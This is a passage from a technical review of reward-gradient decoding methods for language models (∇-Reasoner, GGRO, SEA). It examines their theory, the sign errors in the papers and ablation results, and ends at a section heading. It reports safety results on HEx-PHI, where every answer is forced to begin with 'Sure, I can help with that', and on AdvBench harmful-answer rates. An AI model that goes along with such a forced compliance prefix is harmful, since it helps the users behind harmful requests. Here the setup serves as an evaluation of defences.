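Wang and colleagues give a simplified example from GSM8K. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%, and the task is to calculate his profit. With greedy decoding, the base model multiplies 80,000 by 1.5, gets a new value of $120,000 and calculates a loss of $10,000. ∇-Reasoner replaces the multiplication sign with a plus, so that the calculation begins "80,000 +". The base model continues with 80,000 × 1.5 but still gives the total as 120,000, leaving out the first 80,000. ∇-Reasoner then changes the token "120" to "200", which makes the new value $200,000,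 and the base model correctly calculates a profit of $70,000.

### The three parts of ∇-Reasoner's gradient

At any position in the draft, the derivative of the loss with respect to the token is a sum of three parts:

- **Earlier text.** This part is the base model's log-probability for each token, given everything before it. It pushes the position towards tokens that the base model would expect there.
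- **Later text.** This part estimates how a change of token would affect the probability of the tokens that follow in the draft. It favors tokens that fit the rest of the answer.
- **Reward.** This part is the reward gradient multiplied by λ.

In the house problem, the draft follows the multiplication sign with "1.5 = $120,000". This text makes sense after "×" but not after "+", so the later-text part probably favors keeping the mistake. The reward part has to be strong enough to outweigh it. Once the program has chosen the plus sign, the base model writes a new continuation to replace the old one.

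The later-text part can also help the method. If a solution sets up one equation and then solves a different one, the later text is evidence about what the first equation should have been. Wang and colleagues note that earlier gradient methods often left this part out and judged fluency only from the preceding text.

Because the learning rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 over the 20 steps, a logit moves by only about 0.11 in total. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the gradient raises one token's logit by 0.11 and lowers the other's by the same amount. At a temperature of 0.5, their probabilities become about 61% and 39%. But even without the gradient, drawing again from a 50/50 choice would give a different token half the time, so some of ∇-Reasoner's changes must be ordinary resampling. The reward comparison in step 5 then filters out the bad ones, much as best-of-N does.

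This also suggests that the base model probably already gave "+" a substantial probability in the house problem, since "+" replaced "×" under these settings.

### Three shortcuts in ∇-Reasoner

Without shortcuts, the method would be impractically slow, because every token would need 20 forward and backward passes through two large networks, as well as a new draft of the rest of the answer. Wang and colleagues report that removing any one of their three shortcuts often increases the running time to several hours per problem.

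**Gradient caching** relies on the chain rule, which splits the gradient with respect to the logits into two factors. The first is the derivative of the softmax probabilities with respect to the logits, which takes little compute. The second is the derivative of the loss with respect to the tokens, which requires a pass through both networks. Under the straight-through estimator, the networks receive only the top token at each position, so the second factor stays exactly the same until a top token changes somewhere in the draft. The program stores this factor and recomputes it only after such a change, which avoids more than 63.8% of the network passes that the gradients would otherwise need. With soft embeddings, caching would be only approximate because the input to the networks changes at every step.

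**Draft reuse** avoids writing a new draft for every position. When the program accepts a token, the rest of the draft is already a valid continuation, and its logits are available. This eliminates more than 74.1% of the calls to the base model for generating text.

**Token selection** is the check in step 2. The entropy threshold skips positions where the softmax would block most of the gradient anyway. This threshold is low, since a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7% has an entropy of about 0.25 nats. The gradient threshold skips positions where the base model is uncertain but the choice hardly matters, such as between "so" and "thus" at the start of a sentence. Together, the thresholds avoid 89.2% of the token optimisations.

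### Discrete auto-regressive biasing, the source of GGRO

GGRO takes its formula for choosing tokens from Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*. (Ruqi Zhang is an author of both papers.) Their method, DAB, steers a base model with a function f that gives higher scores to better text. For example, f can be a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative". DAB repeats three operations:

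1. The base model writes a draft.
2. The program computes the gradient of f at the draft's tokens and uses it to draw one "bias token" for every position.
3. The base model writes the text again, with a penalty on each token's logit. The penalty grows with the squared distance between that token's embedding and the embedding of the bias token.

The bias tokens don't have to form a sentence, and they may never appear in the text. If the bias token at some position is "wonderful", the penalty is zero for "wonderful", small for words with similar embeddings, and large for unrelated ones. The base model's logits also affect the choice, so the chosen word can both fit the sentence and lie near the bias token. After 20 rounds for sentiment, or 200 for keywords, the program returns the draft with the highest f.

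To draw the bias tokens, DAB gives token j a probability proportional to

exp(g(j) · (1 − c(j)) / τ)

where g(j) is the token's slope under f, c(j) is 1 for the token currently in the draft and 0 for all others, and τ is a temperature, set to 0.1. The current token always gets exp(0) = 1, and other tokens get more or less than that depending on the sign of their slope.

The argument for this design is that small steps in a continuous space rarely change any tokens, while sampling tokens directly from the gradients can replace many at once. Pynadath and Zhang tested it by steering continuations of at most 50 tokens towards positive sentiment, with a small classifier as the guide. A separate classifier, not used for steering, rated DAB's texts 97.5% likely to be positive on average, compared with 67.0% for COLD and 89.9% for the method of Kumar and colleagues, both of which work in continuous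 space. DAB's texts were also more fluent, with an average perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model) of 11.8, compared with 15.9 for COLD and 34.8 for the other method. This test was much easier than steering a full answer with a general reward model.

### GGRO: one token where the base model is uncertain

Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, changes DAB in four ways. It replaces the classifier with a reward model, intervenes only at high-entropy positions, inserts the chosen token directly into the text, and always takes the highest-ranked token instead of sampling. Lin and Zhang call the inserted token a nudging token, a term from an earlier method that inserts tokens from a small, well-aligned model wherever the base model's predictions are uncertain. GGRO uses the reward gradient instead of this second model.

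1. The base model writes greedily, and the program computes the entropy before each token. When the entropy reaches a threshold, the current segment ends.
2. The reward model scores the segment, and a backward pass gives the reward slope of every token at the segment's first position.
3. The program uses these slopes to choose a nudging token. The base model then writes the segment again, starting from that token and stopping at the next high-entropy position.
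4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are S versions of the segment. The first version has no nudging token.
5. The program keeps the version with the highest reward, adds it to the answer and starts the next segment.

In the painkiller example, the first version might be "Yes, that is fine". If the slopes favor "That" at the first position, the base model writes a second version starting with "That", perhaps "That depends on which two you mean". The procedure keeps whichever version the reward model scores higher.

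The entropy threshold is 1.5 nats for safety and helpfulness tasks and 2.0 nats for reasoning tasks. These thresholds equal the entropy of choosing among about 4.5 and about 7.4 equally likely tokens, respectively, so GGRO acts only at much higher uncertainty than ∇-Reasoner does. On 100 harmful requests, nudging tokens made up 6.3% of the text at a threshold of 2.0, 9.7% at 1.5, and still only 16.2% at 0.5. S is 8 for the 8-billion-parameter model on all tasks, and either 3 or 8 for a 3-billion-parameter model.

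Because the base model writes greedily, versions of a segment can differ only if their nudging tokens differ, so some of the eight attempts could be wasted on repeats. In the toy reward with tokens A and B, the slope at each token points toward the other. A program that follows these slopes would alternate between A and B and produce only two different texts in eight attempts. Lin and Zhang also tried drawing the nudging token at random, which would avoid the cycle, but found that this often inserted incoherent tokens.

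Unlike SEA and ∇-Reasoner, GGRO uses the reward model to score unfinished answers. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that this can be unreliable. They rely on earlier work on CARDS, a score-only method that also divides text at high-entropy positions. Its developers found that such segments tend to be complete units of meaning, and that their scores correlate strongly with the score of the finished answer. This is reassuring for typical segments, but it doesn't rule out errors on the unusual ones that a gradient is likely to produce.

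### The sign in GGRO's formula

GGRO's printed formula, Equation 4 in the paper, chooses the token with the highest value of

exp(−g(j) · (1 − c(j)))

where g(j) is now the reward slope. Because of the minus sign, the formula favors tokens that lower the reward. Suppose three possible replacements have slopes of 5, 1 and −2. Their values are 0.007, 0.37 and 7.4, and the current token's value is 1. The formula therefore picks the token with a slope of −2, the only one of the three expected to make the answer worse. Without the minus sign, the values would be 148, 2.7 and 0.14, and the formula would pick the token with a slope of 5.

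The error probably comes from mixing two sign conventions. In DAB, higher values of f are better. Lin and Zhang call f an energy, which by convention should be low for good text, so they set it to minus the reward. They then insert it into DAB's formula without reversing the sign there. Their explanation of the formula shows that they meant to raise the reward, since it describes looking for tokens whose replacement "would most likely increase the reward".

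The formula alone doesn't show which sign the program uses, but it is probably the intended one. Segments with gradient-chosen tokens had higher rewards on average than segments sampled from the base model, whereas the printed sign would be expected to lower rewards. An implementation based on the paper should still omit the minus sign.

The formula also leaves out the slope of the current token. The first-order swap score is g(new) − g(current), but here a new token's value depends only on g(new), and the current token is assigned zero. Suppose the current token has a slope of 5 and the best alternative has a slope of 1. The swap score is −4, a predicted loss of 4 points, yet even with the corrected sign, the formula ranks the alternative higher because 1 is greater than 0. GGRO can therefore replace a good token with a worse one. The damage is limited because the first version of the segment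 stays in the comparison, so the program can always return to it.

It is also unclear how GGRO shortlists tokens. Lin and Zhang report choosing from the 25 tokens that rank highest under the gradient formula, and cite Pynadath and Zhang for this. Taken literally, this restriction has no effect, since the highest-ranked token is always among the top 25. DAB shortlists the 250 tokens that the base model ranks highest at that position. In GGRO, a shortlist of that kind would stop the gradient from inserting a token that makes no sense in context. Without one, only the reward comparison at the end of the segment protects against such a token.

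### The procedures side by side

| | SEA | ∇-Reasoner | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gradient changes | Logits of the whole answer | Logits of a whole draft, of which only the first token counts | One nudging token |
| Where | Every position | Positions with entropy above 0.25 nats and a gradient larger than 8 | Start of a segment, where entropy reaches 1.5 or 2.0 nats |
| How often | Every iteration, usually for several dozen | 20 steps at about 11% of positions, up to 8 drafts per answer | Up to S − 1 attempts per segment; about 10% of tokens on harmful requests |
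| What keeps the text fluent | Likelihood term, shortlist from the base model, final rewrite | Likelihood term, new continuation from the base model | Base model writes the rest of each segment |
| What the reward model scores | Complete answers | Complete answers | Unfinished answers |

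## What the theory proves and what it assumes

SEA and ∇-Reasoner both rest on a mathematical claim: with the right noise and enough time, gradient steps on a single answer sample from the distribution that KL-regularised reinforcement learning aims at. Wang and colleagues state this as Theorem 4.1 of their paper. Draw an answer x from the base model and let it move according to

dx/dt = −∇L(x) + √2 · noise

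where L(x) = −log p_base(x) − λ · r(x) is the loss that ∇-Reasoner minimises. As time goes on without limit, the distribution of x approaches

p_opt(x) = p_base(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) / Z

This is the KL-regularised optimum with λ in place of 1/β. If the theorem applied to real decoding, a developer could get the effect of reinforcement learning one answer at a time, without training. Wang and colleagues call this a "deamortized" version of PPO, a common algorithm for such training. Steering needs extra computation for every answer, whereas PPO does its computation once, during training, and stores the result in the weights. Yuan and colleagues rely on the same fact for SEA.

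### Langevin dynamics

The moving answer follows Langevin dynamics. A computer approximates it in small steps:

x_new = x − η · ∇L(x) + √(2η) · ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is a vector of random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The gradient moves x towards probable, well-rewarded points, and the noise moves it in random directions. Their balance determines the final distribution, so the variance of the noise must be exactly 2η.

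Suppose the target is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, for which ∇L(x) = x. Without noise, every starting point moves to 0 and stays there. With noise, the points spread out and settle at a variance of 1/(1 − η/2), where η is the step size. This variance is 1.005 for η = 0.01, close to the target's 1, but 1.33 for η = 0.5. The theorem uses continuous time, where this error does not arise.

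### Why the noise stands in for the KL penalty

The proof considers a whole cloud of answers with distribution ρ. Reinforcement learning tries to minimise

F(ρ) = KL(ρ ‖ p_base) − λ · average of r over ρ

F falls fastest when each answer x in the cloud moves with velocity −∇L(x) − ∇log ρ(x). The −∇L term raises reward and likelihood. The −∇log ρ term comes from the KL penalty and moves answers from crowded regions to emptier ones.

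Computing the crowding part would require the density of the whole cloud, but random noise has the same effect on the cloud because it moves more answers out of a crowded region than into it. Each answer can therefore move independently, with noise in place of the crowding part, and the cloud still follows the steepest descent of F. This is called a Wasserstein gradient flow, after the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. F keeps falling until the cloud reaches p_opt, so in this idealised setting even a short run improves on the base model.

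The theorem's signs are correct, but some lines of the printed proof contain sign errors. Taken literally, the proof's last equation for the velocity would move answers towards lower reward.

### Sampling and maximising

∇-Reasoner's algorithm adds no noise to its gradient steps, so the theorem doesn't describe it. Without noise, gradient descent looks for the single point with the lowest loss. Suppose a base model has only three possible answers and λ is 1:

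| Answer | Base probability | Reward | log p_base + reward | Sampling from p_opt | Maximising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0.49 | 28% | 0% |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.80 | 38% | 100% |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 0.70 | 34% | 0% |

The average reward is about the same, 2.06 for sampling and 2 for maximising, but the KL divergence from the base model is 0.30 nats for sampling and 1.20 for maximising. Subtracting the KL divergence from the reward leaves 1.77 for sampling and only 0.80 for maximising, so even a perfect maximiser does not solve the reinforcement-learning problem.

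The gap can be much larger for real text, where one idea has many wordings. Suppose the base model gives a stock refusal a probability of 2% and spreads 50% evenly over 1,000 wordings of a useful answer, all with the same reward as the refusal. Each useful wording has a probability of only 0.05%, so a maximiser always returns the refusal, while a sampler returns on average 25 useful answers for every refusal.

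∇-Reasoner draws its drafts and each new first token at random, but neither source of randomness replaces the noise in the theorem. Noise matched to ∇-Reasoner's learning rates would shift each logit by about 0.47 over the 20 steps, roughly four times as far as the optimiser can move it. The later comparison of drafts also departs from the theorem, because it uses only the reward. In the table, the gradient steps lead to B, while repeatedly keeping the draft with the higher reward leads to C. GGRO's choice among segments also favours C.

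SEA adds noise, but its pseudocode sets the variance to 1 at every step regardless of the learning rate, while the correct variance at SEA's learning rate of 0.1 is 0.2. The actual code probably uses less noise than the pseudocode states, since that much would overwhelm the gradient steps. The noise contributes little to the results. When Yuan and colleagues removed it, the share of harmful answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on AdvBench rose from 5.58% to 6.73%, compared with 65.96% without steering. SEA therefore seems to work mainly as an optimiser.

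### Text as a continuous space

Theorem 4.1 also assumes that a language model's inputs extend to a continuous space, which includes blends of tokens. Even if the distribution over this space is correct, it can give the wrong distribution over real tokens.

The one-coordinate reward from earlier, R(e) = 3e − 4e², shows how sampling in continuous space and then rounding to a token can give the wrong probabilities. Token A lies at 0 and scores 0, token B lies at 1 and scores −1, and the base model gives them equal probability. At λ = 1, p_opt gives B a probability of 27%. Langevin dynamics on the whole line produces a bell curve centred on 0.375, and rounding each sample to the nearer token gives B a probability of 36%. At λ = 10, the reward weight used in SEA, the correct probability of B is about 1 in 22,000. Rounding gives 13%, because the samples cluster around 0.375, a high-scoring blend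 of A and B that is not itself a token.

Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, showed that three earlier gradient samplers for text fail to converge to their intended distributions. They tested two of them on a toy language model with a two-word vocabulary, for which the correct distribution can be calculated exactly. COLD, whose code SEA builds on, ended up far from that distribution. The method of Kumar and colleagues, which returns to real tokens after every step, came close at some step sizes but never matched it. The third method, from *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023), divides the embedding space into cells, one around each token, and is exact only if the cells have equal volume under a bell-shaped weighting. Du and colleagues, who include all three developers of this method, consider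 equal volumes unrealistic for real vocabularies.

SEA and ∇-Reasoner have a further problem because they move logits. Softmax keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 however large the logits grow, so the loss stays within a finite range and every point in logit space has at least a minimum weight. Since the space is infinite, the total weight is infinite too, and no constant Z can scale it to one. Unless an extra term confines the logits, noise will carry them outwards forever. Du and colleagues note the same danger for COLD's relaxed distribution. The problem hardly matters in a run of 50 steps, but it means the theorem wouldn't apply even with unlimited time.

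### A gradient that belongs to no function

In the theorem, ∇L is the gradient of one fixed function. The changes it predicts around any closed loop therefore add up to zero, just as a hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no net height.

The straight-through estimator breaks this rule. Suppose an answer has two positions, each holding token A or B, and earns a reward of 1 only if both hold B. In embedding coordinates, with A at 0 and B at 1, the reward is e₁ · e₂. The estimator evaluates the slope at real tokens, so the slope for B at one position is 1 if B is the likelier token at the other position and 0 if not. Both positions start with B at 60%:

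1. Raise B at position 1 to 90%. B leads at position 2, so the predicted gain is 0.3.
2. Lower B at position 2 to 40%. B leads at position 1, so the predicted loss is 0.2.
3. Lower B at position 1 back to 60%. B no longer leads at position 2, so the predicted change is zero.
4. Raise B at position 2 back to 60%. B leads at position 1, so the predicted gain is 0.2.

The probabilities are back where they started, yet the predicted gains add up to 0.3, so no function has these slopes. Noisy steps along them may still settle into some distribution, but the theorem doesn't determine which one. Soft embeddings avoid this problem because their slopes all come from one function, the product of the two probabilities.

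Adam causes another mismatch, because it rescales the gradient but leaves the noise as it is, which upsets the balance that Langevin dynamics needs.

### Tens of steps instead of unlimited time

∇-Reasoner takes only 20 steps, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that SEA's chains, though longer, are typically too short to converge.

The experiments confirm that the chains had not converged. A converged chain no longer depends on its starting point, so starting from random logits should give the same results as starting from the base model's answers. On TruthfulQA, with the 1-billion-parameter model, random starts lowered the average reward from −3.64 to −5.11. On AdvBench they also lowered the reward, but they cut the share of harmful answers from 5.58% to 4.04%, perhaps because the base model's answers to harmful requests are such poor starting points.

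Convergence could take an extremely long time. If a region of bad answers separates two groups of good ones, the noise has to carry the chain across it, and the waiting time grows roughly exponentially with the drop in log-probability. With SEA's weighting, a drop of one reward point multiplies the waiting time by about 22,000. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Steepest Guidance*, a study of image and other continuous generators, that real data often have many separate peaks, which hinders the convergence of Langevin methods.

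### Guarantees for discrete text

Some gradient samplers have guarantees that don't depend on the continuous assumption, so *Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* (2026) goes too far in stating that adding a continuous gradient to a discrete objective "is not theoretically valid".

*Reward-Guided Discrete Diffusion via Clean-Sample Markov Chain* is right about naive uses of the gradient, but a sampler can instead use the gradient only to propose changes and then check each one against the true objective.

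Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, developed the best-known method of this kind. It uses the token score from which Lin and Zhang derive GGRO's, with a distance penalty that grows as the step size α shrinks, and draws new tokens for all positions at once. An optional Metropolis-Hastings test then accepts the new text with probability

min(1, [p(new) · q(old | new)] / [p(old) · q(new | old)])

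where p is the target and q is the probability of proposing the move. The unknown constant Z cancels. With this test, the chain converges to the exact target over real tokens, even if the gradient is a poor guide.

In the toy case with tokens A and B, the correct probability of B at λ = 1 is 27%. Without the test, the sampler gives B a probability of 45% at step size α = 1 and 28% at α = 0.1. The smaller step is more accurate but slower, because a chain at A proposes B only 3% of the time. With the test, B gets 27% at either step size.

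Zhang and colleagues prove that without the test, the error vanishes as α shrinks if the log-probability is quadratic, as in the toy case. For other targets, their bound includes an extra error that grows with the gradient's distance from a linear function, and nothing suggests that a large reward model's gradient is close to linear. Du and colleagues add that even in the quadratic case, the number of steps needed grows exponentially as α shrinks.

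Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the gradient is useless. One point lies at the peak of a sine wave and another at the trough, so the slope is zero at both, even though one can have a probability of 98% and the other 2%. The Metropolis-Hastings test still produces the right proportions because it compares the actual values at the two points.

Du and colleagues applied the same idea to text, using their samplers to steer a GPT-2 model towards 20-token restaurant reviews about a given type of food. The best sampler succeeded 99% of the time according to a separate classifier, compared with 58% for the method of Kumar and colleagues, and its text was about as fluent as unsteered GPT-2's. This is good evidence that correct sampling can help, but the task was far smaller than steering a full answer with a general reward model. The sampler that could change every position at once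 proposed at most one change per step near convergence, so long answers would take a lot of computation.

None of these guarantees covers GGRO, which omits both the distance penalty and the test and doesn't sample its tokens. Du and colleagues found that without a distance penalty, the test rejected nearly every proposal.

A draft-based method could restore the test. If the base model samples a new continuation after each changed token, the continuation's probability appears in both p and q and cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the two rewards and the probabilities of the old and new token, all of which are computable. SEA, ∇-Reasoner and GGRO don't include such a test.

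Methods that don't use gradients can also have convergence guarantees. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) targets a reward-weighted distribution with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial answers in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the rest. Sequential Monte Carlo methods approach their target distribution as the number of partial answers grows. The argument for gradients therefore has to be that they reach the target faster, which needs to be tested experimentally.

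### A target defined by the learned reward

Even if a method met every assumption, the theorem would guarantee only that it converges to a distribution defined by the reward model's scores. It would not guarantee that high-scoring outputs are good, because the theorem also holds for a reward model trained on random labels.

Suppose answer C in the table is the worst of the three, but the reward model gives it 3 points by mistake. The base model returns C 10% of the time. Exact sampling raises this to 34% at λ = 1 and to 99.99% at λ = 10. A sampler that stopped early or converged badly could well return C less often, and so give better answers than exact sampling.

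## Experiments that isolate the gradient's contribution

GGRO, SEA and ∇-Reasoner all combine the gradient with other steps. All three can generate several versions of a text, and GGRO and ∇-Reasoner keep the one with the highest reward, as best-of-N does. SEA adds random noise and has the base model rewrite the result. Any of these steps could improve answers without the gradient, so beating the unsteered base model is weak evidence that the gradient helps. A better test is to remove the gradient, keep everything else the same and measure how much performance drops.

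### GGRO with and without gradients

Lin and Zhang tested GGRO without gradients on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Without them, GGRO becomes best-of-N applied segment by segment. The base model samples several versions of each segment, and the reward model picks one.

The experiments used three benchmarks. HEx-PHI consists of harmful requests, and the test makes every answer begin with "Sure, I can help with that." The attack success rate is the share of these requests whose answers are judged unsafe, so lower is better. ARC-Challenge and the harder MMLU-Pro are sets of multiple-choice questions.

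| Version | HEx-PHI: attack success | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | MMLU-Pro: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 54.0% | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| GGRO without gradients | 38.0% | 93.0% | 52.9% |
| Full GGRO | 26.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% |
| Nudging token sampled, not top-ranked | 29.7% | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| Top token's probability in place of entropy | 32.0% | 91.0% | 52.4% |

On HEx-PHI, choosing among sampled segments lowers attack success by 16 points, and the gradient lowers it by another 12. On MMLU-Pro, choosing among segments adds 8.8 points of accuracy and the gradient adds only 1.1, or about two of the 210 questions. The gradient's 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge is also two questions, out of 100. Lin and Zhang give no error bars for this comparison, but in their main experiments GGRO's results had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8 points across random seeds. The gradient's effect on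 harmful requests is much too large to be noise of this kind, but its effect on reasoning could easily be chance.

The coverage argument would predict this pattern. After "Sure, I can help with that", the base model rarely samples a refusal, so the reward model has few good segments to choose from. On multiple-choice questions, the base model often reasons correctly without help, so a few samples usually include a good segment.

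The entropy threshold may also matter. GGRO uses a higher threshold for reasoning, so it intervenes less often there. On the first 100 HEx-PHI requests, raising the threshold from the usual 1.5 nats to the 2.0 used for reasoning increased attack success from 26% to 38%, while lowering it to 0.5 reduced attack success only to 25%. A lower threshold might therefore have made the gradient more useful in reasoning. But the threshold also determines how often the reward model chooses between segments, so this experiment doesn't isolate the gradient.

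The gradient raises the reward. On 50 MMLU-Pro validation questions, GGRO's segments had higher rewards than sampled ones, both on average and when Lin and Zhang counted only the best candidate at each step. Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher rewards evidently led to few additional correct answers.

Drawing the nudging token at random from the gradient-based distribution did worse than taking the top-ranked token on all three benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, it answered four fewer questions correctly than using no gradient. On HEx-PHI, random draws kept about two-thirds of the gradient's benefit, so the exact ranking of tokens seems less important there.

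The last row of the table shows the result when GGRO chooses where to intervene using the probability of the most likely token, a simpler measure of uncertainty than entropy. This lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 1.6 points, slightly more than removing the gradient did.

The gradient favors tokens with a steep reward slope, but it also forces the versions of a segment to start differently. Variety alone might help on HEx-PHI, where ordinary samples probably start in much the same way. The version without gradients doesn't separate these effects, because it samples the whole segment and so also changes how the base model writes the rest. A control that is missing would insert random tokens from the base model's 25 most likely and then let the model continue greedily, as GGRO does.

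### SEA without the reward

Yuan and colleagues removed one part of SEA at a time, using their 1-billion-parameter Llama base model. They ran each test with four chains, as in their main experiments, and with a single chain. They measured the share of harmful answers on AdvBench and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA.

| Version | AdvBench, harmful: four chains | One chain | TruthfulQA, truthful: four chains | One chain |
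|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | – | 65.96% | – | 59% |
| Full SEA | 5.58% | 13.65% | 78% | 69% |
| No reward term | 19.62% | 31.15% | 70% | 72% |
| No likelihood term | 12.69% | 25.38% | 71% | 76% |
| No noise | 6.73% | 17.31% | 75% | 71% |
| Random starting logits | 4.04% | 11.73% | 70% | 70% |

The base model's row describes a single ordinary answer, without any chains.

Without the reward term, the gradient comes only from the base model's likelihood, yet harmful answers still fall from 65.96% to 19.62%, more than three-quarters of full SEA's improvement. The average reward also keeps most of its gain, rising from −12.42 to −7.26 without the reward gradient and to −5.61 with it. Best-of-64 has about the same average reward (−7.16) as SEA without the reward term but gives more than twice as many harmful answers (43.85%). Something in SEA that has little to do with the reward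 must therefore be removing harmful content.

The random walk in Langevin dynamics is probably not the main reason for this, although Yuan and colleagues credit it with exploring more possible answers. Removing the noise from full SEA raises harmful answers by only about 1 point with four chains and 4 points with one. Exploring more answers also helps only if there is some way to recognise a good one, and with a single chain and no reward term, the only way is the likelihood. The noise might matter more when the reward is absent, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test removing both.

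Running multiple chains explains part of the effect. Going from one chain to four lowers harmful answers from 13.65% to 5.58% in full SEA, and from 31.15% to 19.62% without the reward term. Picking one of the four chains at random would not change these rates on average, so the program must select among them, most likely by reward. If so, the four-chain version "without reward" still benefits from the reward model's scores and lacks only the reward gradient.

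The single-chain results avoid this problem. In them, SEA without the reward term lowers harmful answers by 34.8 points, and adding the reward gradient lowers them by another 17.5 points, or 91 of the 520 requests. The reward gradient clearly has an effect of its own on AdvBench, though a smaller one than the rest of SEA has.

One possible source of the other 34.8 points is the likelihood term, which pushes the draft towards text that the base model finds highly probable. That text may include stock refusals, and Adam takes steps of about the same size with or without the reward. Another possible source is disruption. The base model's original answers are mostly harmful, so scrambling them in any direction could remove harmful details. Runs that start from random logits fit this explanation, since they have lower rewards than full SEA but also produce fewer harmful answers.

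The final rewrite could also contribute, because one of its two prompts leaves out the user's question, and a model that sees only a damaged draft might well produce something milder than the original answer. Yuan and colleagues never tested SEA without the rewrite, or the rewrite without SEA. Running the program with zero gradient steps would measure the rewrite's effect directly.

An experiment with an 8-billion-parameter base model comes closest to isolating the gradient's contribution. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 75 of the 520 requests. Steering with one chain of 10 steps reduced this to 35, four chains of 10 steps each to 21, and four chains of 50 steps each to 20. Adding three chains thus prevented 14 more harmful answers, while adding 40 steps to each chain prevented only one more. This suggests that either a few steps are enough or much of the benefit doesn't come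 from the steps.

When Yuan and colleagues also tested a weaker reward model with the 1-billion-parameter base model, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.58% to 10.58%. This is further evidence that SEA benefits from the reward model, but the benefit could come from choosing between the four chains as well as from the gradient.

TruthfulQA is much less informative because the test has only 100 questions. With one chain, removing the reward term increases truthful answers from 69% to 72%, but each percentage has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The five one-chain versions score between 69% and 76%, and full SEA scores lowest. With four chains, full SEA beats the version without the reward by eight questions, which is suggestive but could be luck. The reward gradient does raise the average reward with one chain, from −4.55 to −4.11, so a failure to raise the reward does not explain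 why truthfulness did not improve.

### What ∇-Reasoner's rejection rates measure

Wang and colleagues tested the gradient's contribution by measuring the rejection rate, which is how often a new draft failed to beat the current one. With ∇-Reasoner, the rate was 32.8% for Qwen-2.5, 28.9% for its instruction-tuned version and 40.1% for Llama. Their baseline, which used eight ordinary drafts without gradients, had rejection rates of 65.9% to 66.9%.

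The baseline rate follows from a simple argument. Suppose a program draws eight drafts from the same distribution and always keeps the best so far. The second draft has a 1/2 chance of being the best of the first two, the third has a 1/3 chance of being the best of the first three, and so on. The program accepts the first draft automatically. The expected number of acceptances is

H_8 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/8 ≈ 2.72

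The expected rejection rate is therefore 1 − H_8/8, or 66.0%. (This assumes that no two drafts have exactly the same reward.)

However, the baseline and ∇-Reasoner count acceptances differently. The baseline counts the first draft as an acceptance, although there is no earlier draft to compare it with, while ∇-Reasoner treats it only as the starting point. Excluding the first draft from the baseline leaves 1.72 acceptances in seven attempts, a rejection rate of about 75%, which would make the gradient look even better.

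Another difference, however, can lower the rejection rate. The baseline's drafts are independent, while a new draft in ∇-Reasoner keeps all the text that the program has already accepted. If the current draft scores well because of a good opening, the new draft benefits from the same opening. If the current draft's whole lead came from the shared text, an ordinary new continuation would score higher half the time. Plain resampling under ∇-Reasoner's conditions might therefore have a rejection rate between 50% and 75%.

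Even 50% is well above the 28.9% to 40.1% that Wang and colleagues measured, so the gradient appears to help. But it is unclear whether it can help this much, given how little it moves the logits.

### How far the gradient can move a choice

The rough answer below is calculated from the printed settings, not measured by Wang and colleagues, and the released code may behave differently.

With a steady gradient, each logit moves by about 0.11 over the 20 steps, as in the earlier calculation. If one token's logit rises by that much and another's falls by the same amount, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes the odds between them by a factor of

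exp(0.22 / 0.5) = exp(0.44) ≈ 1.55

The gradient raises a token's chance of replacing the only other candidate from 10% to about 15%, or from 1% to about 1.5%. In the 10% case, roughly two-thirds of the replacements would have happened without it.

This also limits the gradient's effect on rejections, because the gradient can influence a new draft only through its first token and the base model writes the rest. The odds that the new draft wins can't rise by more than the same factor of 1.55. If plain resampling won half the comparisons, the gradient could raise this to at most 61%, so the rejection rate would be at least 39%. Llama's rate of 40.1% is just above this minimum, but the Qwen models' rates of 32.8% and 28.9% are below it.

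There are several possible explanations:

- **Unchanged tokens.** Wang and colleagues define the rate as the percentage of candidates from the optimisation step that fail to improve the reward. When the step returns the original token, the program accepts it without comparing drafts. If these cases count as candidates and make up 40% of the total, and the remaining candidates win half their comparisons, the rejection rate is 30% even if the gradient does nothing.
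- **Choice of positions.** ∇-Reasoner intervenes only where the gradient is large. These may be places where the current draft is going wrong, and there an ordinary new continuation could win more than half the time.
- **Larger steps.** The code might move the logits further than the printed settings imply, for example if the gradient changes sharply between steps.

∇-Reasoner lacks a control run that uses the same positions and the same comparison of drafts but takes zero gradient steps. Without that control, the rejection rates, though consistent with a useful gradient, don't show how useful it is.

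Even a good result from that control would not show how much of the gradient's benefit came from the reward. ∇-Reasoner's gradient also includes the two likelihood parts, and Wang and colleagues report no test without the reward part. They also don't report the reward part's weight, λ. If λ is small, the steps mainly make the draft more probable under the base model. The threshold for selecting positions doesn't isolate the reward's contribution, because it applies to the gradient of the whole loss.

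Wang and colleagues also replaced their 4-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one from the same family. Accuracy rose from 80.4% to 80.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 56.8% to 57.1% on problems from the AMC competitions. They conclude that the smaller reward model is good enough. Such small gains would also be expected if the reward gradient contributed little, though the two reward models may be about equally good at judging mathematics. The test can't isolate the gradient's contribution because the reward model also decides which draft to keep.

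### Random directions as a control

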